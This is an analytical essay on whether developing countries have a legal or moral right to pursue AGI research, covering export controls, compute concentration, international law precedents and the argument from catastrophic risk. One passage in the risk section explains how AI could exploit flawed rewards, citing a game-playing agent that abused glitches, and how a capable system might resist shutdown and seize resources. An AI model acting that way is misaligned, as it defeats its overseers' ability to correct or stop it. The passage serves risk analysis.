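# Developing countries and the right to pursue AGI research

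## The technology, the countries and the kinds of restriction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies in a handful of states, chiefly the United States and China, are trying to build it. Some governments and researchers would like to limit the work to those states through export controls, limits on access or a treaty, usually for safety or national security. Such a policy would exclude most of the world's people from building a technology that may change their economies and security even if they take no part. Whether developing countries have a right to pursue AGI, and whether anyone may justly stop them, are moral and legal questions, but the answers depend a good deal on who has the chips and what a given country hopes to do.

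### Terms

People disagree about what counts as AGI. The best systems of late 2026 arguably qualify if the test is doing most desk work as well as a competent employee, but they don't if a system must also run a laboratory for years without help. This disagreement is a practical problem because a prohibition needs a line that inspectors can check.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Confusingly, the US administration has adopted the term as its name for AI in general. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on chip exports, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean AI chips.

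Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the standard rises as systems improve. A frontier state is one whose companies or institutes build such systems.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the peak number of operations each performs per second, times the fraction of that peak they reach in practice, times the running time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

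Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numerical values that encode what it has learned. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send requests there. Anyone can download, run and adapt the weights of an open-weight model. Developers usually keep the training data and code secret, however, and *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that an outsider can't reproduce the model independently without them.

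### Where the frontier stands in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the closed models with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The strongest model that someone in a developing country can download is therefore Chinese and about three months behind the best closed model.

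Three months is probably at the low end of the range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the lag has been four months on average since January 2026. Håvard Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, as one would expect if developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Companies with closed models may also have stronger ones they haven't released.

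The United States and China account for almost all estimated training compute at the frontier, according to a chart by Dror Poleg built on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A bank newsletter, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives 75 and 15 percent, with under 5 percent for the European Union and 5 percent for everyone else. Smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

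The supply chain is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), five American companies held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Four things a country may want

Politicians talk of "sovereign AI", which can mean several quite different ambitions.

A country may want to use frontier systems by paying for access to a model on someone else's servers. This requires an internet connection and a budget, and prices are falling fast.

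A developing country may want to adapt existing models. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a local language or a medical specialty can take only hours on one high-end chip. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. The biggest open models need far more hardware. Kimi K3, a predecessor of the current leader, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top, so the three-month gap applies to those who already have serious hardware.

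A more expensive ambition is for a country to train its own frontier models. Training a national model of modest size is a different goal. A Swiss public consortium did this on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

Finally, a country may want to do research aimed at AGI, such as work on better learning algorithms or on systems that can plan and keep learning over long periods. The leading companies combine this research with training frontier models, but the two can be done separately. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks through careful pruning and curation alone. A small group with good ideas can evidently make up for some missing hardware, though it would presumably still need a large cluster to test whether the ideas work at scale.

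The dispute is mainly about training frontier models and about AGI research, because those could create a dangerous capability in a new place. Hardly anyone proposes to stop a poor country from using a chatbot or tuning one to its own language. But the tools for restricting training also restrict these uses. The same chips train a model and run it for users, so a country that can't import them in bulk for training also can't get enough of them to run models in its hospitals.

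### Which countries

Developing countries are most commonly defined as those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. The Bank sorts 218 economies into four groups by gross national income per person and revises the list every July. A country can change groups because its statistics were revised. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo left the low-income group this year chiefly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent, while Jordan moved up after its statisticians found the economy nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. If a treaty used this classification to give special terms to developing countries, such revisions would affect which countries qualified.

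A copy of the list from an American accreditation body, ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), has China as upper-middle income, India as lower-middle, Rwanda as low, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as high. (The copy misses this year's moves, but none of them affects these five.)

China is a frontier state, but its weakness is chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall by renting compute abroad. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that a fifth of the country's compute is in foreign data centers. China has no comparable shortage of talent. MUFG, citing The Economist, puts China and the United States well ahead of all other countries in top AI researchers. A 2017 government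 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the company DeepSeek names AGI as its aim.

India is much harder to place. The government's IndiaAI Mission began in 2024 with roughly 34,000 GPUs, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Even if each equaled an H100, that would be 0.2 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, though private Indian data centers would add to it. By the arithmetic above, running all the mission's GPUs for 100 days would deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps five times what outside estimates give for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. India could therefore, in theory, train a model with more compute than the 2023 frontier required. It is much more doubtful that it could keep up with the 2026 frontier, which also requires many experiments and enough chips to serve the finished model. India has a big IT-services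 industry to recruit from, but tallies of top researchers go by where people work, so an Indian scientist employed in California counts toward the American total. The mission's declared aim is to build homegrown models that work in Indian languages, which is far less ambitious than a national AGI program.

The Gulf states don't count as developing countries by income, although the UAE and Saudi Arabia both belong to the G77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations. They are worth including because they show that having money to invest in AI doesn't guarantee control over it. The UAE's investment company MGX helped finance OpenAI's Stargate data centers, and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has committed to building on a similar scale. The UAE's official strategy is to lead the world in AI by 2031. Yet both countries depend on American chips and on the firms that operate the facilities,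 as ORF Middle East observes. They also rely heavily on talent recruited from abroad. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between activities that belong to a country's own companies and foreign-owned activities that take place on its soil. They point out that neither gives the government control by itself.

Rwanda has a small part of the 5 percent of compute that MUFG attributes to countries outside the United States, China and the EU. Its government has backed coding boot camps and AI training, particularly for young people and women, and its national AI policy aims at economic growth and a reputation for responsible innovation. The obstacles, such as the cost of internet access, are more basic than a lack of chips. In somewhat older figures from the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a fixed broadband connection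 cost 31 percent of average monthly income in low-income countries, compared with 1 percent in rich ones.

China is hard to classify. If it counts as a developing country, as its income group implies and its government maintains, then a developing country already builds frontier AI, and American export controls are the leading example of a rich state holding back a poorer one. But most arguments for a right to build AGI start from exclusion and dependence. These describe Rwanda far better than China, which has its own laboratories and chipmaker. China might also be one of the few states that a restrictive treaty would allow to continue. It seems best to treat China as developing by income and as a frontier state by capability, and not to generalize from it to countries that have neither chips nor models.

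### The instruments

Chip export controls are the main restriction in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the latest American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, all middle-income countries except Singapore. They also need one to supply any data center outside the United States that rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies. The stated worry is that chips sent to the five countries will be diverted to China, and Epoch AI did find trade data consistent with $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. But the reasons for restricting exports to Brazil have little to do with Brazil itself. And because the rule exempts qualifying buyers with an American parent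 company, an American-owned data center in São Paulo can get chips without a license, while a Brazilian-owned one can't.

Limits on access to models work on closed systems, where the company or its government can cut off customers in certain countries, as in the suspension of foreign access in June 2026.

Limits on publication would keep research findings or model weights from circulating. In a January 2025 rule, the United States restricted exports of certain model weights, but it never enforced the rule and formally rescinded the restriction in November 2026. Washington also debated banning open weights this summer and, according to Mozilla, decided against it.

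Treaty prohibitions would forbid some kinds of development outright, most likely above a threshold of training compute. No such treaty exists.

### Forbidden, refused or too expensive

Strictly speaking, only a treaty or a domestic law forbids anyone to build AI, while an export control is a refusal to sell. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, for example, trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, and no American rule made that unlawful in China. For a country without a chipmaker like Huawei, though, a refusal to sell comes close to a prohibition. American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and one firm makes nearly all leading chips, so such a country has almost no other supplier.

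For most poor countries, lack of money is a more pressing obstacle than export controls. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Ten thousand chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, about 2 percent of Rwanda's annual output, not including the power supply, and the resulting cluster would still be far from the frontier. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Removing all export controls would bring Rwanda no closer to a frontier model, but it would greatly help the UAE, which has the money and lacks only an assured supply of chips.

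A prohibition would eventually disadvantage even the poorest countries. A treaty ban signed now would not take away any option that Rwanda has this year, but it would start to restrict Rwanda once the country could otherwise afford to build AGI. By then, any states that the treaty had allowed to continue would have been working for years without competition.

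## What a right to pursue AGI research would be

A government that asserts a right to pursue AGI may mean only that it does nothing wrong by trying. It may also mean that other countries mustn't stop it, or even that they have to help. An argument for one of these claims often does little to support the others, and the legal texts cited in this debate support some of them much more strongly than others.

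### Liberty, non-interference and assistance

The usual way to separate these meanings comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). A liberty right, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is a permission. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, someone has a privilege to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it. The encyclopedia's example is picking up a shell on a beach. Anyone may take the shell, and whoever gets there first wrongs nobody. A claim right, by contrast, always comes with a duty on someone else, which may be not to interfere or to provide something.

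Suppose Brazil starts an AGI project in a data center outside São Paulo. If it has only a liberty right, Brazil breaks no duty by doing the research, but the United States may still outbid it for chips, hire away its best scientists and decline to sell it anything. If Brazil also has a claim to non-interference, the United States mustn't bomb the data center, sabotage its software or blockade the port where the chips arrive. If Brazil has a claim to assistance, somebody must supply the chips, or the money and training to use them. A claim to assistance is much harder to establish, partly because it's unclear who owes the duty. Every country can easily refrain from bombing Brazil at the same time, but a duty to supply 10,000 chips has to fall on someone in particular.

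Export controls are hard to classify as either a refusal to help or interference. When the US government stops an American company from selling chips to Brazil, it looks like a refusal to help, since the chips come from the US economy. But if the company is willing to sell, the government is getting between a buyer and a seller. This looks more like interference when the seller is foreign too, as when the US uses its rules on foreign-made chips to stop a Taiwanese firm from supplying a Brazilian one. If the US also threatened to punish Taiwan for allowing the sale, few people would call that a mere refusal to trade.

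### Sovereign freedom

The simplest legal ground for the right is that a state may do whatever international law doesn't forbid. Lawyers trace this idea to a 1927 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice. The French steamship Lotus had collided with the Turkish steamship Boz-Kourt on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule authorizing the prosecution. The court disagreed and looked instead for a rule prohibiting it, because "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

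By this reasoning, a country needs no permission to do AGI research. No treaty prohibits it, so Rwanda has the same legal freedom to pursue it as the United States. Calling AGI a weapon wouldn't remove this freedom. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (ICJ 1986), the International Court of Justice, the older court's successor, held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. But a state can't always escape a limit by refusing to sign a treaty. All UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Council has used such decisions to restrict weapons programs in Iraq and North Korea.

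The Lotus principle supports only a liberty right. Serdy (2026), an international lawyer who defends the 1927 Lotus judgment, calls it absurd to treat the absence of a prohibition as a positive right or as an excuse for breaching other obligations. If a Brazilian model escaped and shut down Argentina's power grid, Brazil couldn't defend itself by pointing out that nobody had forbidden the training, because it might still have broken another duty, such as the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. Serdy adds that international law now contains far more prohibitions than it did in 1927.

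States can also remove the freedom fairly easily. Governments disliked the result in the Lotus case and reversed it through treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982. Under these treaties, only the flag state of the accused's ship or the accused's own country can prosecute after a collision. An AGI treaty could likewise end the freedom for the states that joined.

### Protection from force and coercion

A claim not to be bombed has a firmer basis. Even the Lotus judges said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibited the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity, with an exception for self-defense against an armed attack.

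The closest precedent for an attack on a data center is probably Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear research center on June 7, 1981. In *Resolution 487*, the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also recognized the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states, "especially the developing countries", to establish programs of technological and nuclear development for peaceful purposes. This wording echoes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

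A government with an AGI project could quote this resolution almost unchanged, since it covers technology in general. But Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and the inspectors had testified that the safeguards worked. The Council also required programs to be consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. No comparable inspectors can certify that a data center is peaceful. A country that hid an AGI project could therefore rely on the Charter's prohibition of force, which doesn't depend on inspections, but would find it harder to rely on the Council's broader words about technological development.

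Nicaragua's case against the United States at the ICJ concerned several kinds of pressure. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined the country's ports. It also stopped economic aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. The court held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters that each state may "decide freely", such as its economic system. Support for the contras clearly met this test, but the judges didn't think the economic measures did.

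If a total trade embargo isn't unlawful intervention, then refusing to sell one product almost certainly isn't. But the judges added that a state may have to continue trading if it has promised to, and they found that the embargo broke a 1956 commerce treaty between the two countries. A developing country could in principle negotiate a similar legal claim to chips, though the seller would presumably want an exception for its essential security interests, like the one in the 1956 treaty.

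The embargo on Nicaragua concerned America's own trade. It is less clear how the judges would have viewed a rule that stops a company in a third country from selling, and such a rule gives a country cut off from chips its best argument that it is suffering interference. The law supports a strong claim against force and a weaker one against other kinds of coercion, but no general claim to buy.

### The right to science

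Human rights law has something closer to a right to do research. In Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), the UN General Assembly declared that everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) made this binding. The treaty's parties recognize everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China has ratified the treaty. The United States, the main country restricting chip exports, has signed but never ratified it, so it isn't bound by either article.

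The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets the right to enjoy the benefits of science as more than a right to receive vaccines and phones that someone else invented. Under its *General comment No. 25* (2020), everyone also has a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction. Researchers must be free to set up independent institutions, choose their aims and methods, and work with colleagues abroad. The committee pointed out that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Universal Declaration have "participate" where the English text has "share", and that the drafters of Article 15 meant to develop the same idea.

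Any restriction on this freedom must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible with the nature of the right. The committee infers that governments must choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve their aim, and that the burden must not outweigh the benefit. Limits on the content of research, such as a law against studying how machines might plan over long periods, require an especially strict justification. A compute threshold would probably be easier to defend because it restricts the means of research, not its subject, although some large experiments may be impossible to run without exceeding it.

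It also matters whether building AGI is science. The committee adopts UNESCO's definition, which emphasizes testing ideas and validating them through shared data and peer review. A university group that publishes work on learning algorithms fits this definition well. A company that secretly trains a commercial model using mostly known methods looks more like a manufacturer, and the committee gives governments more room to regulate applications of science than research. It also applies precaution (acting against serious harm before the science is certain) more readily to applications than to research. AGI fits this division badly because a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous while researchers are still testing it.

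Drug research is a useful comparison. International conventions restrict work on some controlled substances, and the committee treats these restrictions as limits on the right to science that states have to justify. It asked governments to review the restrictions regularly, because some of the original classifications had little scientific support and substances such as cannabis turned out to have medical uses, but it didn't conclude that the conventions were invalid. By analogy, an AGI treaty could be compatible with the right to science if governments could show the danger and had to revisit the evidence. The committee also calls for multilateral agreements on dangerous technologies and mentions autonomous weapons based on AI.

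The right to science is weaker as a claim against foreign governments. The committee's list of the treaty's core obligations includes a duty not to restrict the movement of "persons, goods and knowledge" beyond what the treaty allows, which could plausibly cover chips. The committee also writes that developed states "should contribute" to science in developing countries, for example by funding education and training, but this is far from a duty to supply a frontier cluster. The committee's general comment isn't binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, although governments and courts may find its reasoning persuasive.

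The right has more force against a researcher's own government than against foreign ones. If India joined a treaty against AGI research, it would have to enforce the ban on Indian researchers, whose rights under the ICESCR it has promised to respect. India would then owe them a justification for the ban, even if no foreign government did.

The same right can count against a national AGI program. The committee wants governments to prioritize public spending on research where the need is greatest, such as health and food. A poor state that put most of its science budget into AGI would have to explain how this served those needs. It might answer that AGI would speed up medical research more than anything else it could fund, but that is a large bet for a country that could adapt someone else's model at a tiny fraction of the price.

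The right to science gives researchers a liberty to do research and a claim against unjustified interference, chiefly by their own governments. It also modestly supports a duty to assist with science in general.

### Development and self-determination

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* in December 1986. Its first article entitles every individual and every people to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" economic, social, cultural and political development. The preamble describes equality of opportunity for development as a prerogative "both of nations and of individuals who make up nations". This wording sounds promising for a government that fears permanent exclusion from AGI.

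The Declaration on the Right to Development passed by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained. The declaration isn't legally binding, as Subedi explains in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introduction for the UN's online law library. Governments have reaffirmed the right many times since, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes it binding on that treaty's parties. But Subedi acknowledges that the declaration doesn't clearly specify what states must do to fulfil their duty to cooperate and remove obstacles to development.

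The right to development is vague, which makes it difficult to derive a right to pursue AGI research from it. One would have to show that a country can't develop adequately without doing AGI research itself, and at present this seems false for almost every developing country. Most could gain a great deal from cheaper electricity, better internet connections and existing AI models. The claim might become true if AGI transformed the world economy and its owners refused to share it.

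Developing countries' own proposals tend to be more practical. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank whose members are developing countries, applied the right to development to AI in *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). The Centre asks for room to make national policy, fair compensation for data, technology transfer and training. It also wants this support to come without intellectual property barriers or end-use conditions that impede local adaptation. The last demand would be relevant to chips sold on condition that nobody trains a large model with them, but it concerns the terms of help and doesn't establish that a country has a right to the chips.

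Self-determination has a stronger legal basis, because it appears in the first article of the ICESCR. Under that article, all peoples may "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". This supports a liberty to choose a technological path and a claim against outsiders dictating that choice by force or coercion. It doesn't guarantee the means. For example, a people may choose to have a space program, but no one else is obliged to provide the rockets.

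Self-determination can also support a different demand, for a say in whether frontier states build AGI. If AGI would change how everyone lives, then peoples who never build it have an interest in that decision, and a laboratory of their own would be a poor substitute for a say in it.

### Whether a government can claim its people's right

Sovereign freedom belongs to states, so a government can invoke it directly. The rights to science, development and self-determination belong to persons and peoples, so a government has to argue that its people hold the right and that, because it acts for them, it may assert the right on their behalf. Subedi thinks the 1986 declaration can be read as giving states the right to development too, for example when they formulate national policy. Even so, the declaration primarily treats the state as owing duties to its people.

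Two African cases that Subedi lists show how this works. In 2003 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated the Congolese people's right to development while their armies occupied part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congolese government had brought the complaint, asserting its people's right against foreign states. In the later Endorois case, the commission found that Kenya's government had itself violated the same right by evicting a community from its ancestral land to make a game reserve.

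A ruler might want advanced AI in order to read every private message, pick out opponents and run a police force without officers who might refuse an order. In this case the argument fails at its second premise, because the ruler doesn't act for the people in the relevant sense. A right that exists for a people's benefit can't justify building a tool to repress them. The declaration's definition of development requires "active, free and meaningful participation" and a fair distribution of the benefits. The right to science also allows researchers to withdraw from projects that offend their conscience, so the ruler can't properly conscript them.

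Other countries may certainly refuse to sell chips to such a ruler, and arguably they must. The South Centre notes that all 193 UN member states have recognized that governments should avoid or stop using AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. But the ICJ's ruling on Nicaragua suggests that other countries may not attack the data center. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of violating human rights and moving toward a "totalitarian Communist dictatorship". The ICJ found that force was not the appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights, and that a country's choice of ideology gave nobody a right to intervene.

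The ruler thus keeps the state's legal protection from attack even after losing the moral argument for the project. This is uncomfortable but has a reasonable purpose, since governments often have their own reasons for judging a rival's regime harshly, and an intervention may kill the people it is supposed to protect.

The example shouldn't count against developing countries in general. A frontier state's government could use AI in the same way, and a democracy such as Botswana doesn't lose any rights because a dictator rules elsewhere. A government should be judged by what it would do with the technology and whether its people can control it, and national income is a poor guide to either. The ruler's conduct also doesn't cancel the rights of individual scientists. A computer scientist under a dictatorship still has a right to study learning algorithms, even if foreign universities have good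 reasons not to give the dictator's laboratories a supercomputer.

### The argument from distributive justice

A more ambitious argument starts from fairness and tries to establish a duty to help. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, contend that closing the gap in AI is a matter of obligation under the ICESCR. The argument goes roughly as follows:

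1. International rules on trade, finance and technology help to determine who gains from AI and who bears its costs.
2. Such rules are just only if they are defensible to the people who do worst under them.
3. The present rules leave the poorest people with very little of the gain.
4. Parties to the ICESCR have promised, in Articles 2(1) and 15, to cooperate internationally to realize the rights in it.
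5. Rich countries that are parties therefore owe cooperation on AI as a duty and not as charity.

Three bodies of thought support the second premise. The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and that these people would accept economic inequalities only if they most benefited the worst off. In their capabilities approach, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge a society by what its people are actually able to do and be. Scholars of third-world approaches to international law (TWAIL) argue that international law developed alongside colonial rule and still favors the states that wrote it.

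Rawls supports the argument less than he first appears to. He designed his principle for a single society and later declined to apply it between countries, which he thought owe one another only enough help to establish decent institutions. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge have argued that the global economy is integrated enough for something like Rawls's principle to apply anyway. Someone who rejects this extension can still accept the argument, but on grounds other than Rawls's principle.

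On the third premise, Effoduh and colleagues cite estimates that Africa has about 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data center capacity. In 2022, roughly 600 million Africans had no electricity. This inequality is enormous, but international rules on AI didn't cause most of it. The fourth premise doesn't apply to the United States, which never ratified the treaty.

Even if every premise is true, an opponent can reply that the duty concerns the benefits of AI, not AGI research. Under Rawls's principle, it doesn't matter where a model was built as long as the worst off do as well as possible. An AI system that correctly diagnoses a patient in rural Rwanda makes her more capable of living a healthy life, whether its developers work in Kigali or San Francisco. Effoduh and colleagues propose four tests of fairness, which cover how benefits are allocated, who bears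 the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and capacity building. In practice, they want poorer countries to have a meaningful share of the profits, access to life-saving applications and influence over governance, all of which a country could have without an AGI laboratory.

The cost of the alternatives strengthens the reply. The same article cites an International Energy Agency estimate that universal access to electricity in Africa by 2030 would cost about $25 billion a year. Anyone most concerned about the worst off would surely pay for that before a frontier training cluster.

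The reply doesn't work equally well against all three theories. Nussbaum counts control over one's political and material environment among the central capabilities, and people who receive a service on someone else's terms have little of it. TWAIL scholars would go further and object that a country which merely receives benefits remains subordinate to the supplier. These are good reasons for a country to want some control over AI, but they don't show that it needs to do AGI research, because it could gain a good deal of control by running open-weight models on its own hardware. Effoduh and colleagues themselves recommend open-weight strategies and phased access to compute. Distributive justice thus supports a claim to assistance with using AI and learning to do science, but not with building AGI.

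### The right to be weighed against danger

Every state has a liberty to conduct AGI research on its own territory until it accepts a rule against doing so or the Security Council imposes one. It also has a claim that other states not stop the research by force or unlawful coercion. Its researchers have a separate claim, mainly against their own government, that any restriction be lawful, proportionate and no stricter than its purpose requires. Nobody has to supply chips for the research unless they have agreed to. The moral case for a government's project, unlike its legal protection from attack, also depends on whether the government is acting for its people.

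This is a modest right, but anyone who would prohibit the research has to give a reason strong enough to override it. The most serious reason is that an AGI project might endanger people in other countries.

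## Whether danger to other countries defeats the right

The argument from danger goes roughly as follows:

1. No state may expose other peoples to a serious risk of catastrophe without their consent or a compelling justification.
2. AGI research at present exposes other peoples to such a risk, and the states that allow it have neither consent nor a compelling justification.
3. Therefore no state at present has a right to pursue AGI research.

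If the argument from danger to other countries succeeds, it removes the liberty right altogether, but the UN Charter still protects the country from force. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over how much risk counts as serious and what could justify imposing it.

### Loss of control and misuse

Developers could lose control of an AI system that pursues goals they never intended. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) explain how this might happen in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Developers train a system by rewarding the behavior they want, but it is very hard to define a reward that captures what they want, and human raters sometimes approve of bad behavior by mistake. One program learned to win a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. A far more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist shutdown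 and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. In the worst case, it could kill everyone without any person intending it.

Misuse requires someone with bad intentions, such as a terrorist who follows an AI system's instructions for making a virus deadlier, or a gang that automates attacks on power grids. A well-meaning government reduces the danger of misuse, as long as thieves can't copy the model's weights, but its good intentions don't protect against losing control of the AI system.

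Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk also asked 241 language models, which mostly gave answers near 10 percent, but those answers probably reflect what people had already published.

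*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a newer survey, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. The 10 percent figure is more relevant here because AI in the rapid scenario is at least AGI, matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

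*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates for a much shorter period. In late 2025, its panel of 272 experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 21 percent, counting both misuse and loss of control. They gave about the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone. Earlier forecasting tournaments that counted only events with at least 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

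Well-known individuals give even higher estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 10–20 percent by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 percent by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that many of these people give no time frame and define "doom" differently.

Nobody has a track record of predicting events like these, so the numbers are summaries of opinion, not measurements. Still, half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of permanent disaster at 5 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

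### The no-harm rule

Premise 1 resembles an established rule of international law. Lawyers trace the rule to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932, and three arbitrators decided the rest of the dispute. In their final award, UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1941), they held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

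Canada was responsible even though a private company ran the smelter, so a government would presumably be responsible for an AGI company in its territory too. But the arbitrators let the smelter keep operating under a system of control they imposed, with automatic gas recorders and weather-dependent limits on emissions.

The smelter had already done provable damage, whereas the feared harm from AGI lies in the future. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, covered future harm in its articles on hazardous activities, which define significant risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer cannot use confidence in its own model as a defense.

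But the Commission's remedy is much weaker than premise 1. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimize the risk, but it needn't guarantee that no harm will occur. Countries that might be harmed are entitled to help design the precautions, but they can't veto the activity. Even if the state neglects its duty, that doesn't make the activity itself unlawful. If Brazil ran a dangerous AGI project, Argentina could demand better safeguards, but these articles alone wouldn't entitle it to demand that Brazil shut the project down.

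The articles aren't a treaty either. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The underlying duty to prevent harm has firmer support, since the International Court of Justice confirmed it in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. International law therefore supports premise 1 well as a duty of care but poorly as a prohibition.

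### Which risks a state may impose

Moral philosophers have also found it hard to say what makes imposing a risk wrong. People have a right not to be killed. If they also had a right against every small chance of death, nobody could drive a car, fly a plane over a village or keep poultry that might breed a new strain of flu. Asking for consent wouldn't help, because any one of eight billion people could refuse and stop everything. Yet imposing some risks is plainly wrong even when no harm results. Someone who points a gun with one bullet in a thousand chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire.

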